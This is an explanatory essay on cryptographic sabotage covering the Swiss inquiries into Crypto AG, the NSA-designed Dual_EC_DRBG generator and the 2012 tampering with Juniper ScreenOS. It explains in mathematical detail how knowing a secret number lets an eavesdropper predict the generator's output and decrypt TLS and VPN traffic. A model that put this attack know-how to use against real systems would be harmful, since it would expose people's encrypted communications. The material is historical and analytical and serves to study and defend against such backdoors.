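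The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad and analysing it. Finding a country willing to provide one took so long that in March 1980 the police chief put off any criminal investigation. The office got a machine from a neighbouring state in 1982, and a year later reported that it could neither prove nor definitively refute the charge of tampering. The machine's circuitry did not match the user documentation, but that could have been a mistake. A stronger version of the same model, sold to a more favoured country, would have been better evidence, since a company can't easily explain two grades of security as an oversight. The office turned its attention to the machines used in Switzerland and had no staff left to investigate who was spying on whom.

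### Bühler's arrest

Iran had reason to distrust its Crypto AG machines from 1986, when President Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto AG equipment. In March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, while he was on a routine trip to Tehran.

The *Post* treats the arrest as a delayed response to these suspicions. Crypto Museum points out that the accusations concerned spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, not rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted somebody to trade for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. That explanation fits better with the fact that Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately.

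The BND secretly paid the $1 million bail, and Bühler came home in January 1993. He had known nothing about the owners or the weak algorithms, but his imprisonment made him suspect that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. The company dismissed him that spring, again against the wishes of the CIA and BND. Bühler talked to journalists and contacted Frutiger. In 1994 both appeared in a Swiss television report, Frutiger with his identity concealed.

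The federal police opened a second inquiry and, between March and November 1994, questioned Bühler and 20 other people, among them current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police had signs that the company might be selling two grades of encryption, but they did not think the evidence justified a criminal investigation. They traced the ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital, but admitted in their final report, in May 1995, that they had not identified the true owners.

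One possible witness was Georg Stucky, a member of the Swiss parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board. In May 1994 a senior justice ministry official urged him to help clear up who owned the company. According to the CIA's history and other files the committee obtained, Crypto AG's management had told him the truth about the ownership that spring. In 2020 Stucky told the committee, through an intermediary, that he had never known he was working for a company owned by American intelligence. In 1997 the police sent Crypto AG, at the company's request, a letter summarising their inconclusive findings, which it could have used to reassure worried customers.

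### Denials and a small number of witnesses

Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor, knew that the charges were true but went on Swiss television to deny them. According to the CIA's history, his performance may have saved the programme. Crypto AG responded to the *Baltimore Sun*'s December 1995 articles with a two-page statement. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, quotes the phrases "pure invention" and "old hearsay" from it. The company also objected that the stories went back 25 years or more, although the CIA's ownership went back that far too.

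Grupe blamed disgruntled employees, which was accurate but incomplete. Der Spiegel (1996) quoted a former employee, under the pseudonym Ernst Polzer, who had been obliged to coordinate his designs with the German cipher authority and said that it had dictated the company's encryption methods. Crypto Museum believes that Polzer was Frutiger. If so, the police informant of 1977, the disguised man on television and the magazine's witness were the same dismissed employee. He was telling the truth about the rigging, but the public had fewer independent witnesses than it seemed. The Motorola minutes in the *Sun* were harder to dismiss because they dated from 1975, long before the quarrel with Bühler, but they did not show who owned the company or how its ciphers were weak.

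According to the Daily Herald, at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended their contracts during the affair without waiting for proof.

### What Swiss intelligence kept to itself

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service already knew who owned Crypto AG while the police were trying to find out. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation reported in November 2020 that the service, then part of the army, had reliable information from autumn 1993 about the American and German ownership and the weak machines. The service wanted to break those machines' traffic itself, so it collected technical details of the algorithms. When the police inquiry began, the service told the police it had no indication that foreign intelligence agencies were behind Crypto AG.

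The intelligence service also misled its own minister. A March 1994 note to the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, about the Bühler affair omitted who owned Crypto AG, although the head of the service knew. Villiger was worried enough by the press reports to ask the army's signals specialists whether its own cipher machines were safe. The CIA's history claims that Stucky told him more, but Villiger told the committee that he remembered no conversation about the ownership.

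Inside the service, only the head and one or two others knew about the operation at any time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note about it, and no defence minister heard of it from the intelligence service until August 2019. The committee accepted that the decrypted messages had been very useful to Switzerland, but held that the service had no right to decide, without asking the government, that its own access and its good relations with the Americans came before a police inquiry.

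### Sound machines from Crypto AG, weak ones from another Swiss firm

Swiss government agencies were also customers of Crypto AG, and the committee found that every check of their machines had shown them to be secure. It credited much of this to inspection by Swiss specialists, who could examine the machines and even influence their design because the company developed and built them in Switzerland. The specialists also found and repaired weaknesses in several types of equipment. The committee considered the skill of checking a cipher inseparable from the skill of breaking one, and noted that the intelligence service's knowledge of weak algorithms helped a great deal. Most customers had no such knowledge to draw on. The signals office also lacked it in 1983, when it studied a foreign machine and could not reach a conclusion.

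Inspection may deserve less credit than the committee gave it. Boris Hagelin had insisted that Switzerland be among the countries that could buy secure machines, so the inspectors may have found no backdoor because Crypto AG's owners had never ordered one for the Swiss machines.

In the other case, the defence ministry learned at some point between 2002 and 2008 that a different Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. The committee did not name the firm, but the broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a summary on the blog Electrospaces, SRF reported that the buyers of Omnisec's weak devices included both Swiss secret services and the bank UBS. Crypto Museum lists Omnisec among the companies that Western intelligence owned, citing unreleased CIA and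 BND papers. The sale of insecure machines is therefore documented, but the evidence that Omnisec sold them and that Western intelligence owned it comes from the press and from papers that the public cannot read. The ministry took steps to fix the problem, but by then the secret services, which were best placed to recognise a weak cipher, had reportedly been using the devices.

The committee concluded that the government should rely on suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Local production gives inspectors better access, but Crypto AG and Omnisec were both Swiss companies. Ownership would be harder to check. The federal police had spent more than a year trying to find out who owned Crypto AG and failed.

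## Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard with room for a secret key

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA designed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian government agencies, adopted it in 2006 and removed it in 2015. Its design was public, unlike that of Crypto AG's H-460, which is still secret. The published design included two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a number that let them predict the generator's output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planned this, though nobody has published the number.

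### Two points on a curve

The generator uses an elliptic curve, the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Two points on the curve can be added to give a third. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* together gives the point *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even if *s* is 256 bits long, but there is no known practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*.

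The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. In the smallest version, the generator's state is a secret 256-bit number *s*, which initially comes from a source of entropy. Each round has two steps.

1. The generator computes *sQ*, takes its *x*-coordinate and drops the top 16 bits. The other 240 bits, or 30 bytes, are the output.
2. It computes *sP* and takes the *x*-coordinate as the next state.

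Programs send some random numbers over the network unencrypted and keep others as keys, so an attacker will often see an output. This is harmless unless the attacker can compute the generator's state from it, which anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can do.

1. The attacker tries all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. About half of them do not match any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates.
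2. For each candidate, the attacker uses the curve's equation to find the *y*-coordinate. One candidate is the real *sQ*.
3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the right one gives *sP*, and its *x*-coordinate is the next state.
4. The attacker computes the output that would follow from each candidate state and keeps the state that matches the real next output.

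The attacker can then calculate everything the generator produces, including secret keys, until it gets fresh entropy.

### A version small enough to check by hand

Powers modulo 23 work the same way, with multiplication in place of the addition of points. Suppose the designer picks *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3. Then *P* is 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. The designer publishes *P* and *Q* but keeps *d* secret.

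If the state is 18, the output is the remainder when 5¹⁸ is divided by 23, which is 6, and the next state is the remainder for 10¹⁸, which is 9. The designer sees only the 6 but can cube it to find the next state, because 6³ = 216 also leaves 9. This works for any state because 5³ = 125 leaves 10, and (5¹⁸)³ is the same as (5³)¹⁸.

| State | Output (5 to the power of the state) | Output cubed, which is the next state |
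|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 12 | 3 |

Anyone can find this *d* by trying powers of 5 until one leaves 10. On the standard's curves the same search is hopeless.

As Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the curves have a prime number of points, so *P* is always some multiple *d* of *Q*. The danger is that somebody may know *d*. A designer can rule this out by computing *Q* from the hash of a published seed. Nobody can find a seed that produces a chosen point, so the designer wouldn't know *d* either.

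### From the NSA to three standards bodies

NIST's standard officially credits two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey. Kelsey later wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that "NSA provided Dual EC DRBG." The project had begun around 1998 in a banking committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

ANSI sells its standards and has few academic members. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, think the NSA took the generator to ANSI first to avoid early scrutiny by university cryptographers. But the ANSI committee's work later moved into a NIST publication that anyone could read, partly because it was hard to get feedback from academics, according to Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*.

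The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was working on its own standard, which did not include the generator. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved ISO's draft. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's text. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that the replacement already contained the *P* and *Q* that NIST later adopted. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG.

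NIST was poorly equipped to judge the design. It had only four cryptographers at the time, according to Kostyuk and Landau. In an internal draft that Bernstein and colleagues quote, Kelsey tried to explain the generator's security, admitted "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for help from someone who understood the mathematics. Elsewhere in the draft he suggested "one of the NSA guys".

Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator at a NIST workshop in July 2004. That October, Kelsey asked him where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that it could have been generated in a more neutral way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

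### Warnings before and after adoption

At least three people outside the NSA had noticed the possible backdoor by the end of 2005. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, described it in a patent application in January 2005. They wanted to patent both the use of the secret number and ways to prevent anyone from having it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with the ANSI committee later that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. It also said other users could reasonably generate their own.

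NIST added an appendix on how to generate different points, but the standard told users to keep the published ones "to avoid using potentially weak points". A product with different points could not get certified under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. The rule was already in ANSI's draft of June 2004, before the appendix existed. A company that wanted to sell the government a product with this generator therefore had to use the NSA's points.

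Two academic papers in the spring of 2006 criticised the generator for a different reason. Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was slightly biased because it dropped too few bits, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack. The obvious repair was to drop many more bits, which Bernstein and colleagues note would also have closed the backdoor. If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, for example, an attacker with *d* would have had to try 2¹²⁸ values. NIST adopted the standard that June without making the change.

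Dan Shumow and Ferguson demonstrated the backdoor publicly in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They did not accuse NIST of planting it. In November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) advised readers to avoid the generator "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and it did not change the standard. Companies were building the generator into their products, though most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use one so slow and suspect. *Exploitability in TLS*, a page on Project Bullrun, a website about the affair, counts hundreds of certified implementations.

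### The revision of March 2007

By the time of the talk, NIST had revised the standard in a way that made the backdoor easier to use. When a program asks for random bytes, it can supply extra data, such as the time, and the generator combines a hash of that data with its state *s* before computing the next state.

In the 2006 version, mixing a hash of the extra data into the state often defeated an attacker who had *d*. The attacker could compute *sP* from an output, but needed *s* itself to combine the hash with the state. Even an attacker who knew the extra data could not compute the next state unless a single request had produced more than 30 visible bytes.

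The revision added another state update at the end of every request. The generator now combines the extra data with a state equal to the *x*-coordinate of *sP*. The attacker can compute that state, and so only has to guess the data.

The revision's official purpose was to protect past outputs if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that mixing in the extra data immediately after each output would have given the same protection with less computation, and would not have helped an attacker. Their technical case is good, but it is weak evidence of sabotage, since committees often choose clumsy repairs. The revision also made no difference to any of the attacks researchers later carried out on real software.

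### RSA's default and the leaked documents

RSA Security sold a widely used cryptographic library, BSAFE, whose default random number generator was Dual_EC_DRBG. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default. RSA denied that it had ever made a contract with the intention of weakening its products, but its denial did not dispute the payment. No copy of the contract is public, so the payment remains alleged.

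In February 2014 RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, said the default had allowed many of the company's toolkits to meet government certification requirements. This explains why RSA would include the generator, but not why RSA would prefer it to the three others approved in NIST's standard, which were all much faster.

The Reuters story followed larger disclosures on 5 September 2013, when the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The reports described the SIGINT Enabling Project, a programme with a budget of about $250 million a year that aimed to make commercial products easier to spy on. One of its listed goals was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

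That goal does not mention any particular standard. The *Times* made the link to Dual_EC_DRBG. It wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered a weakness in a standard that NIST adopted in 2006 and two Microsoft cryptographers found faulty in 2007. It also reported that the NSA had privately called its campaign to get the standard accepted internationally "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name the generator, but the description fitted no other standard, and the *Times* named it five days later.

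NIST reopened the standard for public comment on 10 September and that month strongly recommended against using the generator. RSA gave its customers the same advice. NIST proposed a version of the standard without Dual_EC_DRBG on 21 April 2014 and finalized it on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

### Attacks on real connections

In April 2014, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues published a demonstration of the attack, *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. The next month Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had done it. The paper studied four software libraries that use TLS, the protocol that protects web browsing and much email. The researchers did not know the real *d*, so they replaced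 *Q* in each library with a point whose *d* they had chosen. Then they recorded connections and tried to decrypt them.

When a TLS connection opens, the server usually sends 28 random bytes and a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, all unencrypted. It uses the same generator to make a secret number for the key exchange. An attacker who knows *d* can use the public bytes to find the generator's state, compute the secret number and decrypt the connection. The attacker only has to listen, so the method works just as well on traffic recorded years earlier.

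The difficulty of the attack depends on small decisions that the programmers made for other reasons. The table gives the longest time an attack could take on the team's cluster of 16 processors, and the number of ordinary server processors needed to cut the average time to about a second.

| Library and situation | Longest time on the cluster | Processors for a one-second attack |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 0.04 minutes | 16 |
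| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| Microsoft SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| Microsoft SChannel, from a single connection | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the microsecond unknown | 0.02 minutes | 3 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

BSAFE for C was easy to attack because it saved leftover random bytes for the next request. As a result, the session identifier and the server's random value together always contained one complete 30-byte output and part of another. The attacker did not know where the complete output began, but had only 30 positions to try.

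The Java version took much longer to attack because its session identifier did not contain fresh random bytes. The attacker saw only 28 bytes of an output and had to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16, or about four billion candidates. SChannel, the TLS library in Windows, changed the first four bytes of its session identifier, which also added to the guessing. But it reused a key for up to two hours, so one successful attack could expose every connection made with that key.

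OpenSSL could not run the generator because a faulty self-test shut it down at startup, even though the library had passed government certification. The team fixed the bug in case some company had quietly done the same. OpenSSL was also the only library that mixed in extra data (the time, a counter and the process ID). If the attacker also did not know the counter, each unknown bit doubled the 83-minute attack time.

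The electricity for one attack typically cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar, except in the harder OpenSSL cases. An intelligence service could easily have afforded this for chosen targets. Several of the researchers wrote in a summary on their website that BSAFE for C was probably weak enough for mass surveillance. For the other libraries, they judged that the feasibility of mass surveillance would depend on the attacker's computing power and the volume of traffic.

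A single attack could also reveal a server's permanent signing key if the server signed with the Digital Signature Algorithm or its elliptic-curve version, because anyone who can predict the random number used in one signature can compute the key. The team recovered such keys in its tests. An attacker could then impersonate the server, even if the key itself came from a sound generator.

Few public websites seem to have been exposed. Of the 21.8 million servers that answered the team's scan, only 720 showed the mark of BSAFE for Java. The C version leaves no such mark by default, so the scan could not count the servers using it. About 2.7 million servers appeared to use SChannel, but Windows left Dual_EC_DRBG off unless an administrator enabled it. Websites may not have been the most valuable target, since Juniper Networks used the generator in equipment that protected whole corporate and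 government networks.

### Extended Random

BSAFE for Java and SChannel were hard to attack mainly because the server's opening value in TLS reveals only 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full Dual_EC_DRBG output. In 2008 Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed a TLS extension called Extended Random, which would let both sides send much longer random values. According to the proposal, the US Department of Defense requested the extension and paid for the work.

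With the extension, an attacker who had *d* would have to guess only 16 missing bits, so the attack would take up to 65,536 times less computation. This reduction would matter mainly to an attacker targeting millions of connections rather than one. The extension would also allow attacks on the standard's two larger curves, where ordinary TLS reveals far too little of each output.

The department's stated reason was that the public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues saw no sense in this and knew of no attack that longer values would prevent. The values only have to avoid repeating, and with the existing 224 bits a server could open 10¹⁸ connections with almost no chance of a repeat.

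BSAFE for Java contained the code for the extension, but a single setting kept it switched off. Checkoway and colleagues turned it on and confirmed that it worked, but they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with the extension active. An earlier survey of internet traffic had found programs requesting the extension in about one connection in 77,000, so it was in use somewhere. The body that maintains TLS never adopted the proposal. Extended Random fits a plan to exploit Dual_EC_DRBG better than it fits its official purpose, but no published document links it to such a plan.

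### Does the NSA have the number?

The case that the NSA holds *d* rests on four premises, and the evidence gets weaker from the first to the last.

1. *A suitable d exists.* This is a mathematical certainty.
2. *The NSA chose P and Q.* Kelsey has confirmed that the NSA supplied the generator, and according to him the agency said that it had generated the points itself. This can be treated as documented.
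3. *The NSA learned d when it chose them.* Johnson's email supports this. If *Q* is the public key for a private key *k*, then *Q* = *kP*, and anyone who knows *k* can calculate *d* from it with one division. But Johnson did not work for the NSA, and he may have been describing the method loosely.
4. *The NSA kept d.* No public document shows this directly. The evidence is that the NSA rejected a method that would have left it without *d*, that it had a programme for weakening commercial cryptography, and that the *Times* described memos about this standard. The reported payment to RSA would be further evidence.

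There are some reasons for doubt. In 2007, Schneier could not understand why the NSA would plant such a public and fairly obvious trapdoor in a generator that was too slow for anyone to want. George said the NSA needed the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He also said he had told the standards writers to let other users choose their own points.

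George's account does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer *Q*. NIST could have recommended a new point and still certified the NSA's existing devices with the old one. The NSA would also have had little reason to pay to put the generator in a commercial product if it wanted the generator only for itself. As for Schneier's puzzle, the trapdoor was obvious only to people who read the standard closely, and it stayed in products for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

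The NSA very probably has *d*, or had it once. But Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* explicitly leaves open whether anyone created the generator with a backdoor, while Kostyuk and Landau treat the backdoor as fact. The mechanism has been reconstructed and the NSA's authorship is documented, but its possession of *d* is still an inference. It is even less certain that the NSA ever used *d* to read anyone's traffic, because no decrypted message has become public.

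If the NSA knows *d*, it could prove this by publishing the number, since anyone could then multiply it by *Q* and check that the result is *P*. But if the NSA destroyed *d* or never calculated it, it could not prove that, and outsiders would have to trust its statement.

The arrangement would suit an agency that wanted exclusive access. A rival as capable as the NSA could have broken Crypto AG's weak ciphers, but it could not use this backdoor without *d*. The NSA could have used the generator in its own devices, as George said it planned to, as long as *d* never leaked.

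### Why NIST kept its reputation

NIST let the NSA put a suspect algorithm into an official standard despite repeated warnings. Kelsey blamed NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, an editing committee that paid too little attention to outsiders, and poor record-keeping. A committee member also championed the generator. Kostyuk and Landau add that NIST should have asked whether anyone could have corrupted the generator, but it asked only whether anyone had, and found no evidence of it.

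Even so, most governments and companies kept using NIST's standards. When NIST asked for encryption methods that would resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from people in 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau, who interviewed many of the cryptographers involved, attribute this partly to the goodwill NIST had earned between 1997 and 2001, when it ran an open international competition for a new encryption standard and chose a design by two Belgians. Many experts therefore saw Dual_EC_DRBG as something the NSA had done to NIST. Steve Lipner, a security specialist who chaired a federal advisory board in the field, described it as something "that happened" to NIST.

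NIST also had no real competitor, because no other organisation had the staff, money and standing to bring the world's cryptographers together. A designer whose algorithm NIST approved could expect people everywhere to use it. These advantages may have mattered more than goodwill. Cryptographers who distrusted NIST could still take part, since the submissions were public and anyone could try to break them. Daniel Bernstein, one of NIST's sharpest critics, continued to suspect that it had a private channel to the NSA.

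NIST has since changed its procedures. Under rules it published in 2016, it accepts contributions to a standard only in writing and names the NSA as the designer of anything the NSA supplies, though the law may still require NIST to withhold the names of individual NSA employees. By 2019 it also had more than three times as many cryptographers as when it approved the generator. In August 2024, after eight years of open review, it published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

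These rules would have put the NSA's name on Dual_EC_DRBG from the start and made it harder to keep Johnson's explanation of *Q* hidden. But they would not have revealed whether the NSA had kept *d*. When Kelsey presented the planned reforms in 2015, he said they might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another such case. He thought NIST also needed more in-house expertise and a culture in which staff expected well-funded attackers to try to weaken standards from the inside.

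## Juniper ScreenOS, a weakness that someone else took over

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen security devices in 2008. In 2012 an intruder replaced one of the generator's constants in Juniper's source code. For the next three years, Juniper sent its customers software that probably let the intruder read their encrypted traffic. The case is a good test of exclusive access, the assumption that only the service that planted a weakness can use it.

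### "Four acres of Cray"

An intelligence service that weakens a widely sold product also endangers its own side, which often uses the same product. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes how the United States tries to avoid this by blocking every method of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only it can use them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. He thought the agency had no duty to get such a flaw fixed.

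Exclusive access to most of Crypto AG's machines could last only until a rival caught up with the NSA. A backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG should stay exclusive for as long as its holder keeps secret *d*, the number that links the points *P* and *Q*.

### Two safeguards, neither reliable

ScreenOS is the operating system of NetScreen devices, which filter traffic entering a network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections across the public internet. Customers included the US Department of Defense and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies, according to Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021).

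In October 2013, after press reports about Dual_EC_DRBG, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used the generator safely. It said ScreenOS had its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and used Dual_EC_DRBG's output only to feed a second generator, X9.31, which produced the random numbers that the rest of the system used.

The first safeguard works only if nobody knows the *d* corresponding to Juniper's *Q*, and Juniper has never explained where its *Q* came from. The second safeguard should have been enough by itself, because the known attack needs raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG and X9.31 would have scrambled it.

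*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The fault was in the function that supplied random numbers 32 bytes at a time.

1. It set a counter to 0, to keep track of how many bytes were ready.
2. It called a reseeding routine, which put 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG in a block of memory and copied them to serve as X9.31's seed and key. This routine used the same counter and left it at 32.
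3. A loop should then have overwritten the block with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, until the counter reached 32. Since the counter was already there, the loop did nothing.
4. The function handed over the block, which still contained the raw bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG.

The security researcher Willem Pinckaers found the error within days of Juniper's disclosure in December 2015. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post that collects researchers' Twitter messages from that week, mentions his finding in an update. Several experienced colleagues had read the same code, knowing it probably contained a bug, and missed the error. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use had also missed it.

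### Why the handshake gave so much away

Before two devices can exchange encrypted VPN traffic, they agree on keys in a handshake called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). Each side sends a nonce, a random number used once, and usually sends it unencrypted. The ScreenOS device also picks a secret number *x* and sends *gˣ*, where *g* is public and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The other side picks *y* and sends *gʸ*. Both can then compute *gˣʸ* and derive the keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only *gˣ* and *gʸ* cannot.

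ScreenOS took both its nonce and *x* from the same generator. As in the attacks on TLS, an eavesdropper who knew *d* could therefore compute the secret *x* from the public nonce, and then raise *gʸ* to the power *x*.

The attack was practical only if the nonce was long enough, because it requires at least 26 of the 32 bytes in a point's *x*-coordinate. Until 2008 ScreenOS sent 20-byte nonces, which would have left an attacker 96 bits to guess. Version 6.2 lengthened them to 32 bytes, of which 30 came from one output of Dual_EC_DRBG and two from the next. This left the attacker only 16 bits to guess, and each guess could be tested against the last two bytes. Usually between one and three possible states remained, according to Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. The IKE standards allow nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, but the researchers knew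 of no cryptographic advantage in going beyond 20.

The order of the numbers mattered too, because an attacker can run the generator forward but not backward. A nonce generated after its connection's secret number *x* would help to decrypt only later connections. Version 6.2 usually generated the nonce first, because it kept queues of both numbers and always filled the nonce queue before the other. A programmer reading only the code that writes the message would conclude the opposite, because that code writes *gˣ* before the nonce. In a simplified example, a device that has just started makes four nonces and then two secret numbers. The first connection uses outputs 1 and 5, and the second uses outputs 2 and 6. Each nonce is older than the secret number it is used with, so an eavesdropper can decrypt a connection without having recorded any other. On a busy device, or one that used several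 sizes of key, the order was sometimes reversed, and the eavesdropper then needed a nonce from an earlier connection.

### From Juniper's *Q* to the intruder's, and back

Version 6.2 introduced all of these changes in October 2008. The previous version used X9.31 alone and reseeded it from the system's own entropy once every 10,000 calls. Version 6.2 reseeded it from Dual_EC_DRBG on every call. If it had not reseeded on every call, the counter error would have exposed raw output only occasionally.

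| Date | Change to ScreenOS | Who could decrypt VPN traffic this way |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Juniper adds Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q* | Anyone who knew Juniper's *d* |
| August–September 2012 | Releases appear with the intruder's *Q* | Anyone who knew the intruder's *d* |
| April 2013 | A release appears with a hidden administrator password | Still anyone who knew the intruder's *d* |
| December 2015 | Juniper discloses both changes, removes the password and restores its own *Q* | Anyone who knew Juniper's *d* |
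| 2016 | Juniper announces the removal of Dual_EC_DRBG | Nobody, once a customer has installed a version without it |

The dates are approximate because Juniper's release notes, website and file dates disagree slightly. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, and some have innocent explanations. For example, Dual_EC_DRBG took about 125 times as long as X9.31 to produce the same amount of output, which is a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. The researchers found the change to the counter harder to understand, since version 6.1 had a working separate counter.

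The intruder's 2012 change replaced only *Q* and the expected answer in a self-test. Statistical tests could not have revealed the new *Q*, because the output looked as random as before. An eavesdropper who collected enough nonces could have recognised ScreenOS's version of the generator, because a programming slip meant that a nonce's first and thirty-first bytes were never zero. A sound generator would avoid zeros in both places for 600 nonces in a row less than 1% of the time. But this pattern was the same with either *Q*, so it would not have revealed the change.

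The hidden password was much cruder. It gave full control of a device to anyone who used it to log in remotely, and it was unrelated to the random number generator.

### Decrypting a real connection

Checkoway's team did not know the *d* for Juniper's *Q* or for the intruder's, so to test the attack they bought a Juniper SSG 550M, generated a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and put it into the device's software in much the same way as the intruder had. They also had to correct the self-test and a simple checksum. The device rejects new software that lacks a valid signature only if its owner has installed a certificate for checking signatures, and this device had none.

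They set up three VPN configurations, connected to each with an ordinary VPN program, and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

The test also showed that the difficulty of the attack depended on the customer's settings. Knowing *d* was enough with IKEv2, the newer version of the handshake, but many customers on the older IKEv1 used a shared password that went into the keys, so an attacker had to guess that as well. The researchers used a password they already knew, but a real one could be easy to guess. Checkoway and colleagues cite one VPN provider that told its users to type "vpnserver". A rarely mentioned IKEv1 option that encrypts the nonces would have stopped the attack.

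This account of the mechanism and the sequence of changes is therefore a reconstruction. Nobody has publicly identified a customer whose traffic the intruder read, and Juniper told customers that they had no way to find out whether theirs had been read.

### Who wanted the generator, and who changed it

Comparing versions of the software cannot show why Juniper chose such a slow generator. Bloomberg News reported that the Department of Defense had insisted on the generator and made some future contracts conditional on it. Its sources were a former senior American intelligence official and three Juniper employees who had taken part in the decision or been briefed on it. They said Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor. Juniper had told the researcher Andy Isaacson in 2016 that the generator was a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters story republished by TechCentral.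 Juniper's statement supports the claim that a customer asked for the generator, but the company has never named the customer.

Pressure from the Pentagon would not explain why Juniper used its own *Q*. If the NSA wanted access and had kept the *d* for the published *Q*, that *Q* would have served it better. Juniper may have chosen a new *Q* to keep the NSA out, or somebody may have supplied one that looked safer but whose *d* they knew. In January 2021 members of Congress sent the NSA a letter asking whether it had requested the generator or the different points, according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks* (Office of Representative Stephen F. Lynch). Senator Ron Wyden, who signed the letter, later said that the agency had refused to answer his questions.

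Buchanan thinks the NSA probably placed the backdoor in Juniper's products in 2008. He points to the agency's role in the standard, its secret programme of cooperation with companies and its broad mission to collect information, which are evidence of motive and opportunity. The Pentagon's request is still only an allegation, and the NSA may have known Juniper's *d*, but this is not confirmed.

The intruder's identity is also alleged. Bloomberg News named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters saw. In 2012 the hackers reportedly stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the theft but thought the hackers only wanted trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary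 labeling" without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg dates the hidden password to 2014, but it was already in the April 2013 release. That mistake is a reason for some caution about the article's other details.

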